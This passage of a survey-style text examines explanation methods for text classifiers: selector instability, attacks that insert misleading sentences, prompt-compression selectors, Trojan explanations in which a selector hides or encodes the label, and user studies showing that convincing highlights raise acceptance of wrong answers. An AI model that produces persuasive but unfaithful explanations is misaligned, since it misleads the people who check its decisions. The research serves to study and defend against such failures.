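Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the selectors in real models behave in ways people can understand. They trained two models on the five-label version of SST. The model with HardKuma masks selected 24.9 percent of the words and had an accuracy of 47.3 percent, while the model with sampled masks selected 23.1 percent and had an accuracy of 43.3 percent.

The test replaces one noun, verb or adjective with a word of similar meaning, such as "narrative" for "story". A program hides the original word and uses BERT to generate 30 replacements that fit the sentence. It keeps those that WordNet, a lexical database, lists as synonyms of the original word, and inserts the one BERT ranks highest. Five graduate students checked 100 of these changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same. They considered the original highlight still adequate for the prediction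 in all 91.

Zheng and colleagues counted only replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged. The highlight often changed in these cases, though one would expect it to stay the same.

| Selected or unselected words that changed status | HardKuma (% of replacements) | Sampled masks (% of replacements) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 or more | 1.2 | 0.1 |

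The selection changed in 33.5 percent of cases for HardKuma and 22.6 percent for sampled masks. Some change at the replaced word is reasonable, since the selector is scoring a new word. Changes there made up 78.3 percent of the total with sampled masks but only 29.6 percent with HardKuma. The other 70.4 percent of HardKuma's changes affected words that had not been replaced, often five or more words away from the replaced word.

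Changes occurred across most of the test set, so a few odd sentences do not explain the result. Adjectives and adverbs, which usually express sentiment, were more stable than nouns and verbs. With sampled masks, nouns made up 33.6 percent of all highlighted words but 42.7 percent of the changes, while adjectives made up 30.6 percent of highlighted words and 20.6 percent of the changes.

These figures probably overstate HardKuma's instability somewhat. Zheng and colleagues treated any word with a value above zero as selected, so losing a weakly selected word counts as much as losing a fully selected one. Instability also does not prove that the selector decides the label. A selector that plays no part in that decision could switch between two equally good words, and one that decides the label could be perfectly stable. The experiment does show that a small part of the highlight may depend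 on wording that a reader would consider irrelevant.

Zheng and colleagues also asked graduate students with machine learning knowledge to learn patterns in a selector's highlights. The students saw 10 examples of a sentence before and after a replacement, with the model's real highlights. They then answered 20 questions, each with a real pair of highlights and a mismatched pair. Together, they identified the real pair in 45 of 80 answers, or 56 percent. Guessing would produce 40 correct answers on average, and at least 45 about one time in six. Some students gave reasons based on grammar or unusual wording, and they also reported "lots of guessing".

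Eighty answers are too few to rule out a modest ability to predict the selector, and ten examples gave the students little to learn from. The questions also asked about small changes in a mask, which is harder than recognising that a selector prefers words of praise. Zheng and colleagues still have a strong argument for their main conclusion, that people must understand the selector itself before they can treat its highlights as explanations. If people could see how the selector works, they could recognise a hidden verdict and reject the model. The predictor in these models is already a black box, so if the selector is opaque too, people can inspect only the words that pass between them.

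### Inserting misleading text

A selector should be able to leave out a misleading sentence before it reaches the predictor. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding sentences that do not change the correct label. For instance, "The tea looks horrible" should not affect the rating of a beer's appearance.

One study compared two select-predict models, VIB and SPECTRA, with a BERT classifier that reads the full text. VIB samples its masks during training and limits how much information they pass on, while SPECTRA computes each mask without random sampling. Adding random words or unrelated Wikipedia sentences to the text lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 percent. Sentences designed to mislead lowered them more. The table shows the scores before and after adding these misleading sentences, averaged over insertions at the start and end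 of the text.

| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews (appearance) | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews (cleanliness) | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

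The select-predict models lost fewer points under attack than the full-text model on four of the five tasks, partly because their scores started lower. On SQuAD, the full-text model still had the highest score after the attack, and on MultiRC all three models ended within a point of one another. Both select-predict models finished well ahead of the full-text model only on beer reviews.

The beer result is also evidence against one kind of dominance, in which the selector first classifies the review in the same way as the full-text model. If those selectors had worked this way, the added sentence should have misled them about as often. Their scores fell by less than 6 points, while the full-text model's fell by 34.3. The test cannot rule out that they first classified the review using other features.

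On hotel reviews, the selectors did the opposite of what they were designed to do. Chen and colleagues added sentences of the form "My car is dirty" and counted how often VIB selected the adjective. It selected "dirty" or "clean" 98.5 percent of the time and "old" or "new" 50 percent of the time. In beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5 percent of the time. The hotel selector had evidently learned which adjectives matter for cleanliness, but not to check what they describe.

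Training on human highlights did not help either. VIB trained with them lost 8.8 points on FEVER, compared with 5.2 for the original, and 30.0 on SQuAD, compared with 20.6. On MultiRC, its highlights agreed better with human ones, but they also included the inserted sentence 58.7 percent of the time, up from 35.8 percent for the original. Agreement with human highlights on clean text is therefore a poor predictor of how a selector handles misleading text.

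The position of the inserted sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first but only to 72.1 when it came last. The selector or the predictor must have learned something about where useful sentences tend to occur.

When Chen and colleagues inserted the attack sentence at the start of FEVER texts, VIB was right 91.1 percent of the time if it selected the real evidence sentence and left out the inserted one, and 73.6 percent if it selected the inserted sentence and left out the evidence. They then added random Wikipedia sentences to the training texts and taught the selector to leave them out. This raised VIB's score under attack on FEVER from 82.6 to 87.0, even though the added sentences were unrelated to the texts.

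These scores measure the decision, which can stay correct while the highlight changes. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) therefore examines whether the highlights withstand attacks.

### Selectors kept from the task

Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that select-predict highlights could serve as real summaries if the selector had no access to the task. A selector that isn't given the question cannot determine the answer in advance. They considered this hard to achieve and wrote that no model at the time had this property.

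Prompt compression has since produced selectors that come close. It shortens long texts before a large language model reads them, mainly to save time and money. *Characterizing Prompt Compression Methods for Long Context Inference* (Jha, Erdogan et al., 2024) distinguishes query-aware methods, which shorten a text differently for each question, from query-agnostic methods, which shorten it once for all questions.

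In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a selector that does not use the query. They prompted GPT-4 to shorten meeting transcripts by deleting unimportant words, without adding, changing or reordering anything. GPT-4 did not always follow these instructions, so they discarded the examples with the most new words and those whose short versions matched the originals poorly. They then trained a smaller network on the remaining examples to estimate the probability that each word should stay. The selector keeps the highest-scoring words up to a chosen length.

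If q stands for the question, the arrangement is

h = m_s(x)

y = m_p(h ⊙ x, q)

Only the predictor receives the question, so the selector highlights the same words for "Did the council approve the plan?" and "Who opposed the plan?" It therefore cannot have chosen those words to force a particular answer to either question.

LLMLingua-2's compression reduced accuracy very little on new meeting transcripts. GPT-3.5 answered 86.92 percent of questions correctly from an average of 970 tokens, compared with 87.75 percent from the full 3,003. The loss was larger on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts unlike the training transcripts. The table compares LLMLingua-2 with LongLLMLingua, which is given the question, when each is limited to about 2,000 tokens from texts that average 10,295.

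| LongBench task | Full text | Selector sees the question | Selector does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 39.7 | 39.0 | 29.8 |
| Questions about several documents | 38.7 | 42.2 | 33.1 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 27.4 | 25.3 |
| Tasks with worked examples | 67.0 | 69.3 | 66.4 |
| Synthetic tasks | 37.8 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Code | 54.2 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Average | 44.0 | 48.0 | 39.1 |

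For questions about one document, scores were 9.2 points lower when the selector did not see the question. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to the information in the question. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. The drop is largest when the answer depends on a small detail that seems unimportant without the question, and it almost disappears for summaries.

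The task is harder to withhold from the selector in classification, because the question is the same for every text. A selector can infer from a film review alone that the question will probably be whether the reviewer liked the film. *Task-agnostic Prompt Compression with Context-aware Sentence Embedding and Reward-guided Task Descriptor* (2025) makes this kind of inference part of its method. A small language model writes a task description from the text, without a question from the user, and the system keeps the sentences most relevant to that description.

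How a developer runs a selector can matter as much as its design. *EFPC* (2025) describes a single word-selecting model that is task-aware when given the user's instruction before the text and task-agnostic when given the text alone. A user who sees only the shortened text would have to trust the developer's account of which setting produced it.

*Selection-p* (2024) tests a task-agnostic selector on ten classification tasks and reports an average accuracy of 67.4 percent, the best of the compression methods it compares. Compression generally did worse than no compression, although it helped on some tasks. The selector shortens the worked examples that show a language model how to classify, not the text to be classified, so the result is only indirect evidence of how much a task-agnostic highlight would reduce accuracy.

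These methods aim to preserve a language model's performance, and their selections are long for explanations. A third of a meeting transcript is still about 1,000 tokens. The review about Iran shows their advantage more clearly. A selector trained to preserve information might keep "Interesting movie history Iran disappointed short", since names are hard to reconstruct once removed. The predictor could still be biased against films about Iran, but "Iran" would now be in the highlight. A reader could replace it with "Hawaii", rerun the predictor on the same selection, and see whether the label changed.

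## What a highlight can honestly claim

A user who sees "missed two appointments" highlighted beside a rejected housing appeal learns which words the predictor received. She will probably also guess why the selector picked them, but the highlight looks the same whether the selector was summarising her letter or picking out grounds for rejection.

### Reading intent into marked words

People readily see intentions in things that have none. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people animated shapes, and the viewers attributed emotions and intentions to the shapes. Jacovi and Goldberg think people do the same with classifiers and other models. Someone who notices that a translation system always gives "doctor" a masculine form may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs.

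They take their account of explanation largely from Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research in the social sciences. Miller treats explanation as a social exchange in which one person passes knowledge to another, so people may understand the same explanation differently in different contexts. An explanation combines causal attribution (the steps) with social attribution (the intent). "She drank the water because she was thirsty" gives the intent. A description of her hand lifting the glass would be correct, but most listeners would still want an explanation.

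Marked text lends itself to social attribution because people mark text for many reasons. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) lists several: to memorise a passage, to make a summary for later reading, to pick out an example, or to flag something surprising. A reader who sees a highlight may therefore draw conclusions from the choice of which words to mark, as well as from the words themselves.

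### Modules that don't do what their names suggest

Neural module networks show how a model's behaviour can differ from the intent people expect. Each network runs a program of modules with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a pair of images, the network counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and tests whether the two numbers are equal. Anyone reading the program would expect the find module to locate every dog.

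*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a network's modules behave as expected. In one example, a basic network correctly answered that a sentence was false, but its find module had missed one of the dogs. A single module was doing both the finding and the filtering. Subramanian and colleagues call such a program unfaithful, because a reader can't use it to predict what the individual steps will produce.

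Experts then marked the correct output of each module for 536 examples, and the outputs of the networks' modules were compared with these answers. The highest possible F1 score was 0.89, because the networks could only choose among image regions proposed by another program.

| Network | Accuracy on the final answer (%) | F1 of the module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
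| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting module, with extra training for "find" and "filter" and irrelevant words hidden from each module | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The network with the most accurate answers had the worst modules. Its counting module had access to the image features, so it could find and filter by itself, which left the earlier modules with little useful feedback. A dominant selector is the reverse case, in which an early module does the work of a later one.

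The comparison is limited because an expert can draw the correct output for "find the dogs" but not for "select some words", where the right selection depends on its purpose. Someone has to specify what readers take a selector's job to be before anyone can test whether it does that job.

Jacovi and Goldberg use this case to separate two requirements. The program's causal attribution is correct, but the module names lead readers to expect behaviour that the modules lack. Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation aligned if it is faithful and the model also behaves as people's social attribution leads them to expect. They suggest expressing this as constraints on what each step may decide. For example, if readers take a highlight for a summary, the selector must not choose words to fit a label.

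Developers control the causal chain but not how people interpret it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want them to identify the expected behaviour, then design a chain that guarantees it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that attention to social attribution can make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. It also points out that alignment is a property of an interpretation, since the raw material of an explanation has no meaning of its own. By that reasoning, the same mask could be aligned or misaligned depending on its caption.

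### Eight possible claims

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone might attach to a highlight.

| No. | Claim | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The highlight supports the decision | Evidence |
| 2 | The highlight was selected after the decision | Evidence |
| 3 | The highlight is sufficient for the decision | Evidence and summary |
| 4 | The highlight was selected without regard to the decision | Summary |
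| 5 | The highlight was selected before the decision | Summary |
| 6 | The highlight contains all the information behind the decision | Summary |
| 7 | The pattern of the mask is enough for the predictor to decide | Failure |
| 8 | The highlight explains nothing | Failure |

A summary shortens a text for a question that nobody has asked yet. Evidence supports an existing answer and may leave out other things that contributed to it. Jacovi and Goldberg consider claims 1 to 6 reasonable for a user to believe. Few users would assume claims 7 and 8, which describe what goes wrong with Trojan explanations and dominant selectors.

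Claims 2 and 5 contradict each other, so no highlight could satisfy all of the first six claims. Jacovi and Goldberg also state that a select-predict model cannot guarantee any of them, particularly if both modules have access to the task during training.

### Testing the claims

**Claim 1** is that the highlighted words support the label. The structure guarantees this in a weak sense, because the predictor outputs the label when it receives these words. Most readers will take "support" to mean that the words make the label more likely. Suppose 60 percent of the training reviews are favourable and the selector passes on only "the film". A predictor that has learned nothing from those words will give "favourable" a probability of 0.6, just as it would with no words. Support in the stronger sense therefore requires assuming that the selector passes on informative words. Jacovi and Goldberg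 reject claim 1 because they consider it incompatible with selecting words before predicting a label. That seems too strict, since "The acting is superb" can support a favourable label even if the selector chose it without using any label.

**Claim 2**, that the highlight was selected after the decision, is false for the label the model outputs, because the predictor cannot run until it has the mask. It could be true if a dominant selector internally computes a label before choosing the highlight, but nothing in the design guarantees that this happens.

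**The third claim is that the highlighted text is sufficient for the prediction.** This is trivially true for the model's own predictor, since the highlighted text was its whole input. It doesn't extend to other predictors, as L2X's one-pixel highlights showed. Nor does it extend to people, who answered fewer reading comprehension questions correctly with FRESH's highlights than with human ones.

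The claim may not even hold for the whole model, because pasting the highlighted words back into the system runs the selector again on the shorter text. The selector that passes on "superb" only if the text contains "acting", and otherwise passes on "dull", would now send the predictor an empty text, since neither "acting" nor "dull" is there. So m(h⊙x) may differ from m(x), although m_p(h⊙x) always equals m(x) for a deterministic predictor.

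**Claim 4: The highlight was selected without regard to the decision.** Whether this is true depends entirely on the selector. It holds for a selector that always passes on the sentence about the acting, but not for one that works out the label and then finds a matching word. Joint training does not prevent the second kind, because it rewards any selection that leads the predictor to the correct label. FRESH takes its word scores from a classifier that may already have predicted the label. Prompt compressors that never receive the question come closest to satisfying the claim.

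**Claim 5. The words were selected beforehand.** This is true of the predictor's output, because the selector always runs before the predictor. But a reader is likely to also infer that the label was undecided when the selector chose the words, which is false when the selector is dominant.

**Claim 6 (all the information)** is true of the predictor, provided that "information" includes the positions of the words if the predictor receives them. It is false of the whole model whenever an unselected word affects the label by changing the mask, as "acting" did in the four-word review. The claim can be false even without encoding. For example, a selector could decide that a review is unfavourable because it mentions Iran, then pass on only "dreadful", which is equally strong evidence in any review. That highlight does not encode, but it omits "Iran", the word that settled the label.

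Even a selector that does exactly what users hope for will usually violate claim 6, because it has to process a sentence in order to reject it. Suppose the selector that picks out sentences about the acting leaves out "The plot is thin." If someone changes that sentence to "The acting is wooden", the selector should now include it, and the label may change.

**Claim 7: the mask pattern is enough to recover the decision.** The pipeline's structure makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer would have to test each model separately. The network that Jacovi and Goldberg trained on masks alone could not recover every decision.

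**Claim 8 ("no explanation")** is false if taken literally, because even a dominant selector's highlight correctly shows what the predictor received. The housing appellant could use it to show that the sentence about her hospital stay never reached the predictor. That might not help her much, which is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint about such highlights.

Their statement about the first six claims is therefore too strong if "the decision" means the predictor's output, because the structure then guarantees claims 3 and 5 and the weak form of claim 1. If "the decision" means whatever determined the label, the structure guarantees none of the six. Someone who wants to dispute a decision needs the second meaning, because a complaint about the predictor won't help if the selector had already determined the outcome.

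### Should highlights look convincing?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it would be unethical to train models to produce sensible-looking highlights as a remedy for Trojan explanations, many of which look odd to a reader. They cite Miller's survey, which lists purposes an explanation can serve, including learning, checking someone's understanding, teaching, assigning blame and persuading. A person who asks a model for an explanation wants to understand its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. Training the model for plausibility therefore serves a different goal from hers.

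The conflict matters most when the model is wrong. An honest explanation would let the user discover the mistake, while a convincing one would help hide it. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a deliberate lie. The objection holds even if the model intends nothing, because its developers can be held responsible for choosing a training objective that rewards convincing explanations whether or not the decision is right.

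There is also a good case for using plausibility as a check. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that someone seeking advice may trust a model less if it highlights punctuation. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and its highlights look odd in 40 of the wrong decisions and 45 of the right ones. The chance of an error is then 10 percent overall but 47 percent when the highlight looks odd, so an odd highlight is a useful warning.

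Now suppose the developers train the selector to imitate human highlights until only 1 percent look odd, whether or not the decision is right. One wrong decision and nine right ones still have odd highlights, so the chance of an error given an odd highlight is back at 10 percent, and odd highlights no longer warn users of errors. Users can reasonably judge a model by how sensible its highlights look only if the developers have not optimised for that appearance.

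Some researchers reject the priority this argument gives to faithfulness. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, argue that people need explanations that fit how they reason. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then prompted a language model to explain a classifier's decisions in those terms. In a study with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

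The result is a fair criticism of word highlights for this task. Genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, and people judge them by qualities such as coherence and detail, which a few marked words can't convey. But participants' ratings of trust and persuasiveness don't show that the explanations described the classifier correctly. Naveed and colleagues count persuasiveness as an advantage, but it would concern Jacovi and Goldberg. Naveed and colleagues do acknowledge that free-form explanations can persuade people too strongly without giving them much understanding.

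*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) shows the danger more directly. It asked 63 students to judge whether a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some students saw answers in which the model had highlighted key facts from the question, and others saw the same answers without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that students judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
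| Wrong answers that students judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Students with highlights accepted about 45 percent of the wrong answers, while students without them accepted 28 percent. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall in practice because language models are usually right. On these figures, they would if the model were right more than about 75 percent of the time. But the gain on correct answers is small given how much students varied, and the loss comes when the model is wrong, which is when checking matters.

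These were not select-predict models, but other research suggests a similar conclusion. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study in which highlighted words increased people's trust in predictions even when the words were random. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was correct. Plausibility may be a useful check in principle, but readers may not apply it critically.

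### What readers infer

Jacovi and Goldberg define alignment by what users expect, but they derived the eight claims by analysis, without asking any users. They acknowledge that expectations depend heavily on the task and the use. The lack of user data is a serious gap, because a developer who doesn't know whether readers expect a summary or evidence can't tell which claims to guarantee. In a follow-up, *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) propose a framework for what people are likely to understand from explanations, but their evaluation of existing methods is qualitative.

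Schuff and colleagues measured a narrower kind of understanding. They showed 50 people 150 review sentences each, with the words in darker or lighter shades of red, and asked how important a particular word had been to the model. The colours were random, so participants could not rely on a sensible pattern. Colour had by far the largest effect on their answers, as it should. But word length, sentence length and how positive or negative the word was also affected the ratings.

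The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people partly substituted their own opinion for the model's. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were unsure why a full stop would matter. If a selector used full stops to signal a label, such a reader would discount them. Word length affected ratings again in a German fact-checking study and in a study with importance scores computed from a real model. The effect of positive and negative words did not recur in the real-model study, so the evidence for it is weaker.

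Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that how important a word seems also depends on how its neighbours are marked. This may be a problem for training penalties that favour connected highlights, since they can lead the selector to highlight "is" between "acting" and "superb" merely to fill a gap.

All three of Schuff and colleagues' studies asked about importance, so they do not show whether readers assume that the selector chose its words before or after the decision. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a user study of other kinds of explanation, gives some idea of how people treat such gaps. Participants correctly interpreted what an explanation stated but had trouble recognising what it left unspecified, and explanations that were easy to understand were also likely to mislead them.

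In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) examined how such errors arise by interviewing nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation listed the smallest changes that would have produced a better score. All nine participants understood which changes it recommended, but seven also assumed that the listed factors had been the most important for the original score, which the explanation did not establish.

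A reader who assumes an unselected word is irrelevant would be making a similar mistake, and more information may not correct it. When Xuan and colleagues showed participants several explanations side by side, some used the extra ones to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered participants' questions with further explanations did not reliably help either, because it never told them why their first inference was unsupported.

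Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells users what the current explanation cannot establish, then offers one that can answer their question. In a study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported inferences. The study used loan data instead of text. It also tested the two steps together, so it does not show that a warning alone would be enough.

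### A caption for the highlight

For a text classifier, the equivalent of the first step would be a caption stating the highlight's limits. The second could be a button that lets the user edit the text and rerun both modules. The housing appellant could then delete the sentence about her hospital stay and see whether the decision changed.

A caption such as "The decision was based on these words" would invite her to believe claim 6. "The model decided after selecting these words" would be no better, because the selector may already have settled the outcome. An accurate caption has to describe the predictor's input without implying that the predictor alone made the decision, and it has to mention the influence of the hidden words. One sentence can do this:

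> The part of the system that produced this label received only the highlighted words, but another part chose them after reading the whole text, so the other words may also have affected the label.

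## Predicting first, then selecting and checking

A caption can warn readers that the selector may have settled the label. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design that rules this out by producing the label before the selector runs. They call it predict-select-verify, and it has three steps:

1. The predictor reads the full text and outputs a label, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector picks a highlight h to support this label.
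3. The predictor reads only the highlighted text. The highlight passes if m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

Suppose the predictor labels the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" favourable. If the selector picks "thin", the predictor will probably output "unfavourable" from that word alone, and the selector must select different words. "Acting superb" should produce "favourable" and pass. At least one highlight always passes, because selecting every word reproduces the full text.

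### What the new order guarantees

With X for the text, H for the mask and Y for the decision, as before, the steps become

Y = m_p(X)

H = m_s(X, Y)

check: m_p(H ⊙ X) = Y

```
X ─────→ Y
│        │
└──→ H ←─┘
```

The label comes from a classifier that reads the full text, and the later steps only attach an explanation to it. No arrow leads from H to Y, so the selector cannot affect the decision. Replacing it with one that proposes random words would leave every label, and therefore accuracy, unchanged.

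The reversal also makes sufficiency more secure. A select-predict model may label its highlighted text differently from the full text. Here the check has already classified the highlighted text with m_p, which is what the system would use to classify it.

In exchange, the design no longer guarantees that the predictor didn't see the words outside the highlight. The predictor now reads the housing appellant's whole letter, so she can no longer say that it never received the sentence about her hospital stay. A highlight of "missed two appointments" doesn't show whether the hospital sentence affected the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this because they want the highlight to serve as evidence for a decision, not as a complete record of what influenced it. They argue that the new order can guarantee the three claims on their list that describe evidence.

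### Fact and foil

Many highlights may pass the check. If the predictor outputs "favourable" whenever its input includes "superb", 256 of the nine-word review's 512 possible masks pass. Some will be useless to a reader, so the selector needs another rule to choose among them.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research on how people explain things. An explanation usually answers the question "why this rather than that?" The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative. In their example, "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

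In classification, the fact is the predicted label c, and the foil is some other label ĉ. The user chooses the foil and marks a highlight h that she thinks supports it. The predictor then reads h alone. If it does not output ĉ, she learns that these words are not enough to lead it to the foil. If it does output ĉ, the program looks for the smallest extension of h that brings back the original label:

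h_c = argmin |h + h_Δ|, subject to |h_Δ| > 0 and m_p((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

Here h_Δ marks the added words, and the vertical bars give the number of selected words. A numbered procedure later in the same paper has the opposite condition, starting the search when the predictor does not output ĉ. This must be an error, since there would then be no foil prediction to overturn.

Suppose a user thinks that the film review should be unfavourable because of the word "thin":

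| Text given to the predictor | Output |
|---|---|
| The full review | Favourable |
| thin | Unfavourable |
| thin acting | Unfavourable |
| thin superb | Favourable |

The highlight h is "thin", and the extension h_c, "thin superb", adds "superb". She learns that the predictor does treat "thin" as grounds for an unfavourable label, and that "superb" outweighs it.

### The Siemens article

Jacovi and Goldberg tried this on AG News with a fine-tuned BERT model. They used articles the model had misclassified and took the correct label as the foil. One article has the headline "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". According to the article, a software flaw in the company's newest phones might reduce earnings in the handset division. The correct label is Business, but the model predicted Sci/Tech.

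For this article a program chose h automatically. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest using the longest highlight for which the model outputs the foil. The results were as follows:

| Text given to the predictor | Output |
|---|---|
| Headline and body | Sci/Tech |
| Body alone | Business |
| Body and "Siemens" from the headline | Sci/Tech |
| Body and "Cell" from the headline | Sci/Tech |
| Body and "Users" from the headline | Sci/Tech |

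BERT splits "Cellphone" into pieces, one of which is "Cell". Any one of the three additions reverses a label that the whole body supports. The result for "Siemens" is particularly useful to a developer. The body already begins with that name, yet a second mention at the start of the article was enough to change the label, so the developer might check whether the model gives headlines too much weight.

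Starting from the longest highlight has a drawback. If h is the longest highlight that produces the foil, adding any hidden word makes a longer one, which by definition can't produce the foil. In a task with two labels, every hidden word would restore the original label, so the extension would explain nothing. AG News has four labels, so an added word could also produce one of the other two. The search is more informative if h has to be an unbroken passage or if a person chooses it. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider the manual version more useful.

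The housing appellant could use the manual version by marking the sentence about her hospital stay as grounds for acceptance. If the predictor outputs a rejection when given only that sentence, she can complain that the model misjudges it. If it outputs an acceptance, Jacovi and Goldberg say this complaint fails, because the model provably treats the sentence as evidence in her favour. She could still argue that the words in h_Δ, perhaps "missed two appointments", should not outweigh it.

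### The cost of the search

Jacovi and Goldberg find h_c by brute force, with a program that tries the possible extensions one after another. A text of 20 words has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. The Siemens article has 42 words and about 4.4 trillion subsets, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 139 years. Only 903 of these subsets are unbroken passages. Extending a long highlight also takes few runs. If the highlight is the whole body of the article, only the ten headline words are left to add, and testing them one at a time takes ten runs.

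A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem in general. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that finding the smallest passing subset is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common component that turns negative numbers into zero. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. They also prove that guaranteeing a subset even roughly as small as the smallest is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, so a heuristic may still do well on ordinary texts.

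### Are Trojan explanations impossible?

The selector can't influence the decision, because it can only support a label that already exists. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that dominant selectors and Trojan explanations become impossible. But they define a Trojan explanation by how the highlight carries information, which the check does not control.

Suppose the predictor outputs "favourable" when it receives nothing informative. A single comma then passes the check for every favourable review. A selector biased towards short highlights will choose the comma, which will baffle readers as much as the default class did in a select-predict model. The selector also receives the label before it chooses, so it could encode the label in the position of the words it selects, as long as those words pass the check.

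Passing the check also doesn't show that the highlighted words were the reason for the original decision. The check compares the predictor's outputs on two different texts, and the predictor may reach the same label in different ways. It could label the full review about Iran unfavourable because of "Iran", and label "disappointed" unfavourable because of that word's usual meaning. The highlight "disappointed" would pass, even though it wasn't the reason for the original label. A developer would again draw the wrong conclusion and look for the fault in the wrong place, although no selector had hidden a decision from her.

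Experiments with shortened inputs show that a highlight may contain very little and still pass the check. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input while the model's prediction stayed the same. They measured a word's importance by how much removing it would lower the model's confidence, which they estimated from the gradient. One reading comprehension model received a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", which the procedure reduced to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

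The same happened on other tasks, often with only one or two words left. Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the models had classified correctly and showed people either the original or the reduced versions. The models made the same predictions on both.

| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
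| Sentence pairs: the second follows from the first | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| Sentence pairs: neither follows nor contradicts | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| Sentence pairs: contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| Questions about images | 76.11 | 40.60 |

When people had to choose between a reduced input and one of equal length made by deleting random words, they chose each almost equally often on most tasks. The remaining words were evidently enough for the models' predictions but gave people little information.

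Jacovi and Goldberg describe this experiment as removing "significant" tokens, although it removed the least important ones. They consider it successful debugging because it revealed that the models accept tiny, badly formed fragments as evidence. That interpretation is reasonable, but the value of the discovery depends on how much the fragments differ from real inputs.

Another question from Feng and colleagues was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage named the practice sites of two teams, the Broncos and the Panthers. The procedure removed "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence barely changed. A developer can confirm that the model ignores the team name by asking about the Panthers instead. The finding about the one-word question "did" is harder to use, because nobody will ask the system such a question, and its behaviour there may have little to do with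 how it handles full questions.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about meaningless inputs. They therefore trained the models further, with an added reward for spreading probability across the possible answers when an input had been reduced. The average reduced question in reading comprehension grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. Reduced inputs in the other two tasks grew less, from 1.50 to 2.20 words for sentences and from 2.30 to 2.87 for image questions. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed on any task. Highlights that pass the check can still be very short after this training.

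### Texts outside the training data

Zheng and colleagues object that the contrastive procedure runs the predictor on sentences with words masked out, which are unlike its training data. Its outputs on these sentences could be arbitrary, and both the check and the search for h_c depend on those outputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already planned for this. Their predictor is a model such as BERT, which first learns language by filling in masked words, and they include randomly highlighted texts when they train it to classify. As in REAL-X, the random highlights keep the predictor from learning to read a private code in the selector's highlights.

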